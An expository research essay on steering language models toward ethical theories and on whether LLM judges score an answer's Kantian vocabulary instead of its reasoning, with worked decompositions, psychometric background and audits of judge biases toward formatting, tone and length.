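# Separating style from substance when judging steered language models

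## Steering, judges and the difference between register and content

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is the model's internal state at that point. People usually change how a model answers by prompting, which means putting an instruction in the text. In steering, an experimenter instead adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the internal states while the model writes, without changing the wording of the question. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models more flattering, humorous or malicious, and recently to make them argue from a chosen ethical theory.

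One steering experiment can yield thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a second language model, the LLM judge, decide whether the steering worked by scoring each answer according to a written instruction. They take a rising score as a sign that the model has moved toward the intended trait or view. For a philosophical view, this inference can fail, because an answer can take on a Kantian's vocabulary and solemn tone while its argument stays the same.

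### How a steering vector is made and used

The model case is the persona-vector recipe, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025 in *Persona Vectors* and which many later experiments reuse. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out its steps. The experimenter begins with five pairs of system prompts, standing instructions that precede the user's question. For the trait "humorous", one prompt in a pair tells the model to use jokes, puns and playful language, and its partner tells the model to stay serious and avoid any attempt at humour. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which makes 200 answers. For every answer the experimenter records the internal states at one layer and averages them over the answer's tokens. The steering vector is the average for the humorous answers minus the average for the serious ones:

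v = (mean of h over the target answers) − (mean of h over the neutral answers)

To steer the model, the experimenter replaces each internal state h at the chosen layer with h + αv as the model writes. The multiplier α is the dose, which pushes toward the trait when positive and away from it when negative. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the states average (2, 5, 1) for humorous answers and (2, 3, 2) for serious ones, the vector v is the difference, (0, 2, −1), and a dose of 1.5 adds (0, 3, −1.5) to each state.

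Doses from different experiments cannot be compared without knowing the length of each steering vector and the size of the internal states it is added to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used doses from 0 to 2.5, while *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) steered one model at 2,000 and another at 200. Kelkar and colleagues first shrink every vector to length one, whereas Zeng and colleagues keep the length that results from the subtraction. The model steered at 200 received a lower dose than the one steered at 2,000 because its internal states are smaller.

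Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, use a variant of the recipe to build vectors for Kantian deontology, in which an act's rightness depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends only on the resulting welfare. They compare an instruction to give a decision and its reasons with an instruction to do the same under a defined theory, and record the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before it has written anything.

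In every variant, the difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sides of the contrast. The prompts that Izawa and colleagues use for "passionate" mix style with content. Some of them ask for vivid language and allow exclamation marks, which their partner prompts forbid. But they also tell the model to present every challenge as a chance to grow, while a partner prompt tells it to treat challenges as risks. This second contrast changes what the answer claims, and not only how it is worded. The subtraction combines style and content into one direction, and no later step separates them.

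A judge can also be used while the steering vector is being built. A model told to be humorous does not always manage it, so experimenters filter the answers before averaging. *Neural Transparency* (2025) kept answers to trait-eliciting prompts only if their trait rating was above 50 out of 100, and answers to the opposite prompts only if their rating was below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) required at least 50 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence. A judge can also guide the choice of layer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested steering at many layers in turn and picked, for each trait, the layer with the highest trait score among those where coherence stayed at 50 or more. If the judge mistakes Kantian vocabulary for Kantian reasoning, the error therefore enters before the final evaluation, because the answers richest in that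 vocabulary pass the filter and the search selects the layer that best produces it.

### What a judge receives and returns

For each answer, the judge receives a description of the trait, the question and the answer. In Izawa and colleagues' protocol, it returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or the word REFUSAL if the model declined to answer. Following Chen and colleagues, the researchers calculate the trait score from the judge's twenty most likely tokens instead of using the number it would print. They keep the whole numbers between 0 and 100 and average them, giving more weight to the likelier ones, so a score can be fractional, such as 87.9.

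The description in the judge's instruction determines what the score measures, and it often covers several things. The instruction for "passionate" combines enthusiastic language, calls to action and the framing of challenges as opportunities in one score.

A second score measures coherence, because strong steering breaks the text. Kelkar and colleagues tested a vector built from the role of a pacifist, and it left a model repeating "the truth that is the truth". Ordinary ability tests can miss this kind of failure. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, moved by no more than half a percent for five of their six traits, even at steering strengths that made the written answers incoherent. Their coherence scale runs from text that is not valid English (0) through rambling (50) to an answer that shows a clear grasp of the question (100).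 The judge is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct or logical, so a mistaken answer can still score 100. A high coherence score therefore shows that the text is readable and relevant, but not that it contains an argument, Kantian or otherwise.

In an example from Izawa and colleagues, a model prompted to be funny is asked how to recycle household items. Without steering, the answer scores 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence, and its jokes are mixed with advice to rinse bottles, flatten cardboard and take batteries to a collection point. Adding the humour vector at a dose of 1 raises humour to 91.2 and lowers coherence to 45.6. The steered answer drops the advice about bottles and batteries, and the advice that remains (clear out the bin, keep rubbish out of the blue one, label things) sits among confused riffs on film stars. The lower coherence score reflects the confusion,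 but neither score measures the lost advice.

Human readers agree with this judge, at least on easy cases. Three annotators compared pairs of answers and picked the one with more of the trait, and their choices matched the judge's scores 92.8% of the time. For coherence the figure was 91.7%. But Izawa and colleagues had built each trait pair from one answer scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30, so the agreement shows that people and the judge detect the same large differences. It doesn't show which features of the text they relied on, since a strongly Kantian answer and a plainly neutral one normally differ in both vocabulary and argument. Agreement between two judges has the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues checked their judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, against GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar curves as the dose grew, but the curves would also be similar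 if both models responded to the same surface cues.

### Style, register and content

Style is an answer's wording, tone, length and formatting. Register is the part of style that identifies a kind of speaker or text. Readers recognise a legal contract, a sermon or a page of Kant by its vocabulary, tone and formality. "Maxim", "duty", "universal law" and "merely as a means" belong to the Kantian register. Content is the answer's claims, its reasons, their application to the case and its decision.

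In practice, register and content seldom change independently, even when an author tries to vary only one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human preferences, describes style as closely related to tone or format and illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One is blunt and the other warm, but some of the advice also differs. The blunt reply recommends practising the slides a few times, while the warm one recommends a single run-through and picking out one or two points for the audience to remember.

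The content of an answer to a moral question can usefully be divided into four levels. The first is the position the answer names, such as Kantian ethics. The second is the reasons, meaning the considerations the answer treats as settling the question. The third is the application of those reasons to the facts of the case, which can be missing even when the answer states a principle correctly. The fourth is the decision. A named position is the easiest of the four to produce, and Xu and Sun's scoring instruction gives no credit for it alone.

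In one of their cases, the levels change by different amounts. A teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student and follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without any special instruction, the model OLMo-3-7B chose to talk to the student, saying that falsifying evidence is dishonest, could harm someone innocent and could damage trust in the school. When prompted to reason as a Kantian, it made the same choice but named the theory, argued that nobody could will the falsifying of evidence as a universal rule, and objected that it would make the student a means to an end. The prompt would therefore appear to have no effect if a researcher recorded only decisions, and a very large effect if they counted Kantian terms.

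Kelkar and colleagues report an example in which steering changed a model's prose but not its decision. Posing as John Locke, they put an empiricist view of knowledge to Gemma 2 27B and steered it with a vector built from the role of a sceptic. The unsteered model had sided with Locke, but the steered model wrote that it "must respectfully disagree" with his dismissal of innate knowledge. When the model had to choose between two fixed options on the same example, steering did not change its choice. They therefore treat the excerpt as an illustration of phrasing only.

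### Four answers to one question

The table gives four short answers to the question "May I lie to a friend to spare her pain?" Two rest on welfare and two on Kantian reasons, and each argument appears once in plain words and once in the Kantian register.

| | Plain words | Kantian words |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare reasons | No. The lie would ease her pain tonight, but she will probably find out, and then she will be hurt twice and stop believing you when you comfort her. It would cause more pain than it prevents. Tell her the truth, gently. | No, duty forbids it. To act on the maxim of deceiving her would ease her suffering tonight, but she will probably discover the deception, and then she will suffer twice and no longer credit your word when you console her. Such a maxim brings about more suffering than it prevents. The moral law commands you to tell her the truth, gently. |
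| Kantian reasons | No. Even if she never found out, you would be managing her instead of letting her make up her own mind about the facts. And your lie works only because people expect honesty from a friend; if everyone lied in such cases, nobody would believe yours. Tell her the truth, gently. | No, duty forbids it. Even if she never discovered the deception, you would be treating her merely as a means and not as a rational being who sets her own ends. Nor could you will your maxim as a universal law, for universal deception of this kind would destroy the trust on which your own depends. The moral law commands you to tell her the truth, gently. |

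The two welfare answers differ only in register, and so do the two Kantian ones. Answers in the same column share a register but give different reasons. All four answers reach the same decision and none names a theory, so neither the decision nor the naming of a theory can explain why a judge scores them differently.

The welfare answer in Kantian words is the difficult case because it uses the terms duty, maxim and moral law but supports honesty only with a prediction of how much the friend will suffer. If she would never discover the lie, that argument would fail. Both Kantian answers would still hold, because both include an explicit statement that discovery doesn't matter. A reader can therefore test an answer without relying on its vocabulary by changing a fact about consequences and checking whether the case for honesty still holds.

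In the welfare answer, "duty" and "moral law" are only a matter of wording. They would stand for claims of their own in a treatise, but a utilitarian can also speak of duty and mean whatever produces the least suffering, and the answer uses the words for nothing more than that. "Merely as a means" is harder to treat as wording, because it is a technical term whose meaning "managing her" captures only roughly. Philosophical vocabulary carries distinctions that plain words blur, so a translation between registers is seldom exact. Register is therefore harder to separate from content here than when comparing a cheerful weather report with a gloomy one.

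Suppose a model gives the plain welfare answer, and an experimenter then steers it toward Kant and the judge's Kantian score rises. The new answer may still argue from the forecast of suffering but use the language of maxims. It may give the Kantian argument in everyday words, change both argument and vocabulary, or only add a sentence naming the theory. A judge that responds to register as well as reasons can give a higher score in every one of these cases, so interpreting the rise requires checking whether the wording, the position named, the reasons, their application or the decision changed. Even a full check would cover only the reasoning stated in the answer. Xu and Sun likewise caution that their scores do not measure the model's internal reasoning.

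For some steering targets, a change of style is the goal. One pair of prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly results with a text to a friend about the same quarter, to obtain a formality vector. If steering with that vector produces stiffer sentences and the judge's formality score rises, the higher score is correct. The same holds for a cheerful tone and for several of the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues tested, such as sarcasm and hyperbole.

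Many traits combine style and content. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, includes both flattery, which is largely a matter of tone, and agreement with false statements, which is a matter of content. Zeng and colleagues tested steering on eight traits of a primary-school teacher in two models. Steering clearly raised "creative/playful" in both models and "passionate" in one, which they attribute to the visible changes in response style that such traits bring. Patience and gentleness barely changed, but they already scored at least 70 out of 100 before steering, so they had less room to rise. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that steering vectors change style more easily than content.

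Unlike formality, an ethical theory is mainly a matter of content rather than style. Xu and Sun observe that a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend and disagree only when, for example, a lie would save a life. When they agree on what to do, they differ in their reasons, so a steering vector that adds only a theory's vocabulary has not steered the model toward that theory.

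## Why one score mixes how an answer sounds with what it argues

Suppose an experimenter steers a model toward Kant and the judge's Kantian score for an answer rises from 30 to 75. Write that score as J(C, S), where C is the answer's content and S its style, and let 0 mark the unsteered answer and 1 the steered one. Steering changes content and style together, and the experimenter sees only the total:

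gain = J(C1, S1) − J(C0, S0)

To divide the gain between wording and reasons, the experimenter also needs scores for two answers that steering does not produce, one with the old reasons in the new wording and one with the new reasons in the old wording. The four answers about lying to a friend cover every combination of reasons and wording, and the table gives each an invented Kantian score.

| Invented scores | Plain words (S0) | Kantian words (S1) |
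|---|---|---|
| Welfare reasons (C0) | 30 | 62 |
| Kantian reasons (C1) | 48 | 75 |

The fully Kantian answer scores 75 − 30 = 45 points more than the plain welfare answer. There are two routes from one to the other, and they divide the gain differently.

| Route | Content contributes | Style contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reasons, then the wording | 48 − 30 = 18 | 75 − 48 = 27 |
| Change the wording, then the reasons | 75 − 62 = 13 | 62 − 30 = 32 |
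| Average | 15.5 | 29.5 |

Neither route has a better claim to be the right one, since the steered model did not change its reasons before its wording or the other way round. Averaging the two (game theorists call the result a Shapley value) is a reasonable convention, but it hides the five-point difference between the routes. That difference is the interaction:

J(C1, S1) − J(C1, S0) − J(C0, S1) + J(C0, S0) = 75 − 48 − 62 + 30 = −5

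The interaction is negative because Kantian reasons add five fewer points when the answer already contains Kantian words. This would happen if the judge had already raised the score for "moral law" and so raised it less for the argument. If the interaction were zero, it would not matter whether the words or the reasons were added first. If it were positive, Kantian words would add more points when a Kantian argument accompanied them.

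The total alone doesn't show any of this. A judge that responded only to reasons could give 30 to both welfare answers and 75 to both Kantian ones. The gain of 45 would be the same if a judge responded only to vocabulary and gave 30 to both plain answers and 75 to both in Kantian words. Increasing the dose doesn't help, because a larger dose still changes content and style together. The error can also affect which vector an experimenter chooses. With the invented judge, a vector that changed only the wording would gain 32 points and one that changed only the reasons would gain 18, so an experimenter who picked the higher score would keep the vector that didn't change the argument.

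Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address a similar problem in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative reviews can suggest a large effect of sentiment even when sentiment has no effect on the scores. They therefore define an attribute's effect as the change in score when only that attribute changes. They also distinguish between removing the attribute from answers that have it and adding it to answers that lack it, and warn that the two effects can differ substantially. In the invented example, removing the Kantian reasons from the steered answer lowers its score by 13 points, while adding them to the unsteered answer raises its score by 18.

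The method estimates such effects from rewritten answers. The proof that it works assumes that any accidental changes made by the rewriter shift the score by the same amount whatever the value of the attribute under study. If a rewrite meant to change only the reasons also changed the register, an interaction of −5 would violate that assumption, but only slightly.

### A vector carries more than its name

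In a clean experiment on Kantian reasoning, steering would change the answer's reasons and affect the score only through them. The philosopher James Woodward requires this of any intervention. Every causal path from the intervention to the effect must pass through the thing being tested. An intervention that affects the outcome along two or more paths is called fat-handed. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) applies the term to experiments on biological mechanisms. Adding a Kant vector is fat-handed if it affects the judge's score through the answer's vocabulary as well as its reasons.

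Xu and Sun also point out that their contrast between a Kantian and a neutral instruction varies both whether the model is asked to use an ethical theory and whether that theory is Kant's. The vector reflects both differences, so the steered answer might cite more principles of every kind, including fairness and harm, without becoming more Kantian. The decomposition would count this under C because it is a real change of content. Therefore, even a reliable content contribution of 15.5 points would not show that Kantian reasons produced it. In the worked example, Kantian reasons did produce it, but only because the four answers contain exactly two arguments, one from welfare and one from Kant.

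An experimenter could try to fix the contrast by building the vector from pairs of texts that differ only in the target concept, such as a Kantian argument and a welfare argument both written in plain words. But writing such pairs requires separating content from register, just as the evaluation does.

### A judge can treat words as reasons

Even with a perfectly clean vector, the judge's own habits would still affect the score. Human raters have a similar problem, known as the halo effect. In 1915 Edward Thorndike studied how two large industrial corporations rated their employees on intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other traits. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) reported that the ratings of different traits correlated very highly and very evenly. He concluded that raters thought of each man as generally rather good or rather inferior,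 and that this impression influenced their rating of every trait.

If a steered answer sounds like Kant, a judge influenced by that general impression would rate its reasons as more Kantian than they are. Strictly speaking, a halo effect involves several ratings, so a judge that gives only one score cannot show it. That judge may make a simpler error and count Kantian vocabulary as evidence of the trait. The halo effect becomes a risk when an experimenter asks the same judge to rate content and style separately, because its impression of one can affect its rating of the other.

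Good essays tend to be good in several ways at once, so high correlations between trait scores don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measured the correlation that remained between trait scores after fitting a statistical model to the ratings. Language models and people scored the same traits on one calibration. The language models' median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No model had a higher value than the more halo-prone human on either set. These ratings were of essays rather than philosophical positions, but they give no reason to think that replacing the model with a human reader would remove the problem.

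Steering can make a model use Kantian vocabulary without making a Kantian argument, and a judge that relies on vocabulary can then overrate the answer. Vocabulary is a sensible guide in ordinary text, because people who write "universal law" and "merely as a means" usually are making a Kantian argument. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered one would cancel the error if the judge overrated both answers by the same amount, but the error grows with steering.

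*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes the same problem in a system of several cooperating models. The researchers meant to count falsehoods that a model asserted, but their judge counted any incompatible statement, including a model's report of a teammate's mistake. The gap between the two counts varied with the treatment, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise. A more capable judge did not fix this, because the fault was in the question the judge was given. Labels from three capable models reproduced the failure when the researchers scored them in the original way.

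### What it takes to show that a score measures reasons

In psychological testing, the underlying problem is called construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures the construct its users say it measures. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates when the question arises with a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is enough for someone who uses the test only to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures anxiety proneness has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

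Some of their further evidence is positive, such as the test's correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. The evidence against the rival explanation, that the test measures academic ambition, is a lack of correlation. If the test measured ambition, scores should be related to social class, vocational aims and values, but in their example those correlations are negligible.

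The same applies to a judge's Kantian score. If a vector raises the score, that confirms a prediction about the judge. It doesn't establish the claim about a construct, that the vector makes the model reason more like a Kantian, because the vector may instead make the model sound more like one.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a low correlation between a measure and measures of things it is supposed to differ from. Too high a correlation with a test of something else can invalidate a test.

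In a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Ratings of two different traits agreed far more than two measures of the same trait, so the ratings mostly reflected the method. A reader who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

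Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two language models reading the same text under the same instruction is close to reliability. Agreement between a judge's score and the steered model's decisions in cases where Kantians and utilitarians disagree would be closer to validity.

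Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for LLM judges. A verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the construct, and it should change when a minimal edit changes the construct. They prove that the measures of these two conditions are independent. A judge that gave every answer 50 would satisfy the first condition perfectly and fail the second, while the invented judge above responds to a change of reasons but also adds 32 points when only the wording changes. In their experiments, judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under harmless edits scored only 0.319 for responding to real changes. Removing a judge's sensitivity to style would therefore not guarantee that it responds to a change of argument.

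Chen and colleagues also report that models given only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Guessing between two answers would match about half the labels, so 55% is little better than chance. But 67% suggests that a judge can agree with the labels fairly often without assessing what they are supposed to record.

### What the usual baselines leave in

Steering studies commonly compare answers steered by a vector with unsteered answers and with answers steered by random vectors of the same length. Subtracting the unsteered answer's score, J(C0, S0), gives the total gain of 45 but doesn't show how much comes from content and how much from style.

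A random vector controls for the possibility that any disturbance of the internal states would raise the score. Xu and Sun show algebraically why this is not enough. Divide the effect of the Kant vector v into a part specific to Kant's theory and a general part that comes with any request for a theory, and do the same for the random vector z. Then:

effect(v) − effect(z) = [specific(v) − specific(z)] + [general(v) − general(z)]

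The second bracket disappears only if the two general effects are equal, and they normally are not, because a random vector contains no request for a theory. The same argument applies to vocabulary. If a random vector raised the invented score by 2 points, the Kant vector's advantage would be 43, which would still include nearly all the points due to its vocabulary. A vector built in the same way for a rival theory is a better control because it contains the same general request, but it adds that theory's vocabulary instead of Kant's.

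These baselines can rule out that steering had no effect, or that any disturbance to the model would have produced the same result. But neither keeps the style fixed while changing the reasons, so neither can show whether the score reflects how an answer sounds or what it argues.

### Whether philosophy can be separated from its vocabulary

The decomposition assumes that all four answers in the table can exist, which a philosopher might deny. Kant's "maxim" is the principle on which a person acts, and using the word already implies that moral judgement assesses principles and not only outcomes. The phrase "merely as a means" distinguishes permitted ways of using people from forbidden ones. Removing such words would remove part of the argument. On this view, no plain answer has exactly the content C1, the 48 in the table is the score of a different and poorer argument, and the split between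 content and style has no determinate value.

Martha Nussbaum defends a broad version of this position in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She argues that a text's style expresses a view of what matters, and that conventional philosophical prose cannot fully state some views about how to live. If so, plain wording is not neutral either. It may suit arguments about pain and trust better than arguments about rational agency, in which case a plain rewrite would lose more of a Kantian answer than of a utilitarian one. That loss would lower J(C1, S0), making style's contribution look larger than it is and content's look smaller.

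In his 1918 essay *Thought*, Gottlob Frege distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, which can be true or false, from the colouring of its words. He held that choosing between "horse", "steed" and "nag" changes only the colouring. Some philosophical vocabulary, however, changes the thought. Replacing "merely as a means" with "as a means" changes what the sentence forbids, so by Frege's standard "merely" is part of the thought. Kantian language therefore includes both solemn phrasing, which is style, and technical distinctions, which are substance.

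Baumgartner and Gebharter, writing about mechanisms rather than texts, offer a way to test this dispute empirically. Their example is the leaf movement of a mimosa, which depends on the release of potassium in certain cells. If researchers keep looking and never find a way to move the leaves without affecting those cells, they argue, the best explanation is that the processes in the cells make up the movement rather than merely accompany it. Similarly, if nobody could change an answer's reasons without changing its register, that would support the view that the register makes up part of the reasons. The welfare and Kantian answers, both written in Kantian words, are evidence against this strong claim because they share a register but argue differently.

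Translating in the other direction, from Kantian words to plain ones, is harder to do without changing the reasons. Even repeated failure would not prove that the words and reasons are inseparable, because the translators might be bad at it. Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that their criterion can only receive inductive support, and *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* reports that, without further restrictions, fat-handed interventions, which affect several variables at once, are not enough to infer constitution.

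A defender of separate measurement can reply that two answers can be scored as equivalent without being perfect synonyms, as long as they give the same reasons, apply them to the same facts, and both hold or both fail when the facts change. Campbell and Fiske support part of this reply by holding that the line between a trait and the method of measuring it depends on the tester's purpose. A researcher can treat register as the trait when studying formality and as a nuisance when studying moral reasoning. The line may still be hard to draw in practice. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of their framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the obstacles to the framework's wider use.

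"You would be managing her" and "you would be treating her merely as a means" work as paraphrases when the question is whether to lie to a friend, because both imply that the lie is wrong whether or not she finds out. They work less well for a surprise party. Hiding the plans also manages what the friend knows, so the first sentence seems to rule out the party. The second, the Kantian formula, arguably allows it, because she would share the purpose if she knew. "Using her for your own ends in a way she could not agree to" is a better paraphrase of the formula, but it is longer, which changes the style again. Two answers can therefore count as having the same content in some cases and differ in others.

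Xu and Sun's judge passed several checks with altered answers. It gave no credit for application when an answer reasoned about a different situation, and padding barely changed the application score. It also gave an inverted Kantian argument no credit for application or for supporting its conclusion. The checks they list do not include a Kantian argument restated in plain words, which is the case the objection concerns.

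A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed only weakly with the first about how Kantian the answers were. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.34 across the three models tested, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian score. This may be because the judges differ on how much of Kant's theory an answer must contain before its reasons count as Kantian. The second judge gave lower Kantian scores on average, which fits that explanation, but a uniformly stricter judge would not by itself produce a weak correlation. The two judges' scores still supported the same overall conclusions about prompting and steering.

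The reply supports the claim that an answer's reasons changed, but it doesn't justify treating 15.5 and 29.5 as exact quantities. The objection is also stronger for the Kantian row of the table, where the move from 48 to 75 adds technical terms that may also add content, than for the welfare row. The welfare score rises from 30 to 62 even though the argument is still about how much the friend will suffer. An objector could say that "maxim" shifts attention from this one lie to a policy of lying, but an experimenter can delete the word and score the answer again. Experimenters can therefore test how a judge responds to Kantian vocabulary by using answers that contain no Kantian reasons, without first deciding how much of Kant's meaning is lost when his terms are translated.

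## Experiments that change an answer's style and keep its content

Researchers audit a judge by giving it two versions of an answer with the same content but different styles and recording whether its verdict changes. This estimates the effect of style alone, J(C0, S1) − J(C0, S0). For the invented Kantian judge, that effect was 62 − 30 = 32 points. Most of the audits below ask the judge how good an answer is, not how Kantian it is, and they vary formatting, length or tone.

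### Sarcasm and wrong facts

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) audited judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate ratings of correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, without saying how to weigh them. Averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges implicitly give style and completeness the most weight.

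These correlations only weakly support that conclusion. The same judge produced all the ratings, so a halo effect could have pulled the style rating toward the overall one. Models that write polished answers may also be more accurate.

A second experiment gives better evidence because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers directly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite their best-scoring model's answers in an obnoxious tone while keeping every factual claim, and the model's score fell by 96%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered the score by 63%, and making the wording bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%. The score fell by only 13% when the researchers altered one important fact in each original answer by hand, for example by changing a condition that always held into one that never held.

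Tone alone can therefore greatly lower a score. But the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer and the factual edit affected only one claim, so the figures don't show that judges give tone seven times as much weight as truth. An obnoxious tone is also a fault in an assistant, so some penalty is reasonable.

### Markdown and plain prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers for which it is harder to say that either style is a fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in two forms, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The content was meant to be identical, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Each of five judges saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The bias score is

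b = P(judge prefers the markdown answer) − P(judge prefers the prose answer)

The score runs from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown). If a judge never called a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean it chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%. Soumik used the same formula for length, with 50 pairs in which one answer was meant to be a padded version of the other. There, a positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

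| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, maths | Markdown, creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

The order of the answers hardly mattered. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for the one in first place exceeded 0.04.

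GPT-4o favoured markdown for maths and prose for creative writing, although its average preference was close to neutral (+0.10). Each topic score comes from only ten pairs, so the individual values are uncertain. Still, all the judges except Llama showed a much weaker preference for markdown in creative writing than in maths. A judge with a low average on mixed questions may therefore still be influenced by style in a philosophical essay.

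The paper's tables show that three judges clearly preferred the longer answer, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. According to one passage, however, every judge preferred the shorter answer. The tables are more credible, because the passage seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that, as Soumik explains, confused the longer answer with the answer in first place. In another 25 pairs, one answer had about 60% of its text removed. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so they can recognise missing content even when they also favour padding.

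To check whether a preference for markdown might simply reflect that it is easier to read, Soumik and one volunteer each compared the two versions of 30 answers. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that the first four judges are biased. The gap is large for the Gemini models, but the human figure comes from two people, one of them the author, who agreed on only 53% of the pairs, close to what chance would produce. This suggests that readers have no settled preference, but there is too little data to determine the right rate.

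Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown more than any other remedy tested, from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude. However, it also raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. Swapping the order of the answers barely affected the preference for markdown.

Combining step-by-step reasoning, a five-part scoring guide and order swapping raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on a standard set of comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its markdown score also rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. A judge can therefore agree more with people without becoming less sensitive to style. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

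The bias score measures how consistently a judge prefers one style, not how strongly. A judge that rated every markdown answer 81 and the same answer in prose 80 would choose markdown every time and have a bias score of +1, although style added only one point. Steering studies usually rate answers one at a time, so they need to know how many points style changes a rating by, which this audit doesn't give.

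### Adding the cue to the worse answer

A preference between two equally good answers might disappear when one of them is clearly better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested this with a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. For most of the style cues, a language model removed the cue from the preferred answer and added it to the other, changing as little else as possible. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still picked the answer people had preferred.

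The measure is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite. Across all twelve kinds of bias, it ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging. The table gives the figures for three cues that matter for register.

| Judge | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Specific detail and complex terminology |
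|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 12.2% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | 61.9% | 45.5% | 75.1% |

The stronger general-purpose judges were much more vulnerable to formatting than to terminology, while GPT-3.5 and the two specialised judges were more vulnerable to terminology. A judge's response to markdown is therefore a poor guide to its response to jargon. The terminology results don't isolate the effect of jargon, though, because the same rewrites also added specific details such as numbers, which are claims and therefore content.

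Some of the changed verdicts are noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from right to wrong 384 times, but it also changed from wrong to right 291 times, although the rewrites were designed to mislead it. GPT-3.5 showed far clearer signs of bias, with 1,087 changes from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. Accuracy on the original pairs didn't predict resistance to the cues. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally accurate, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%.

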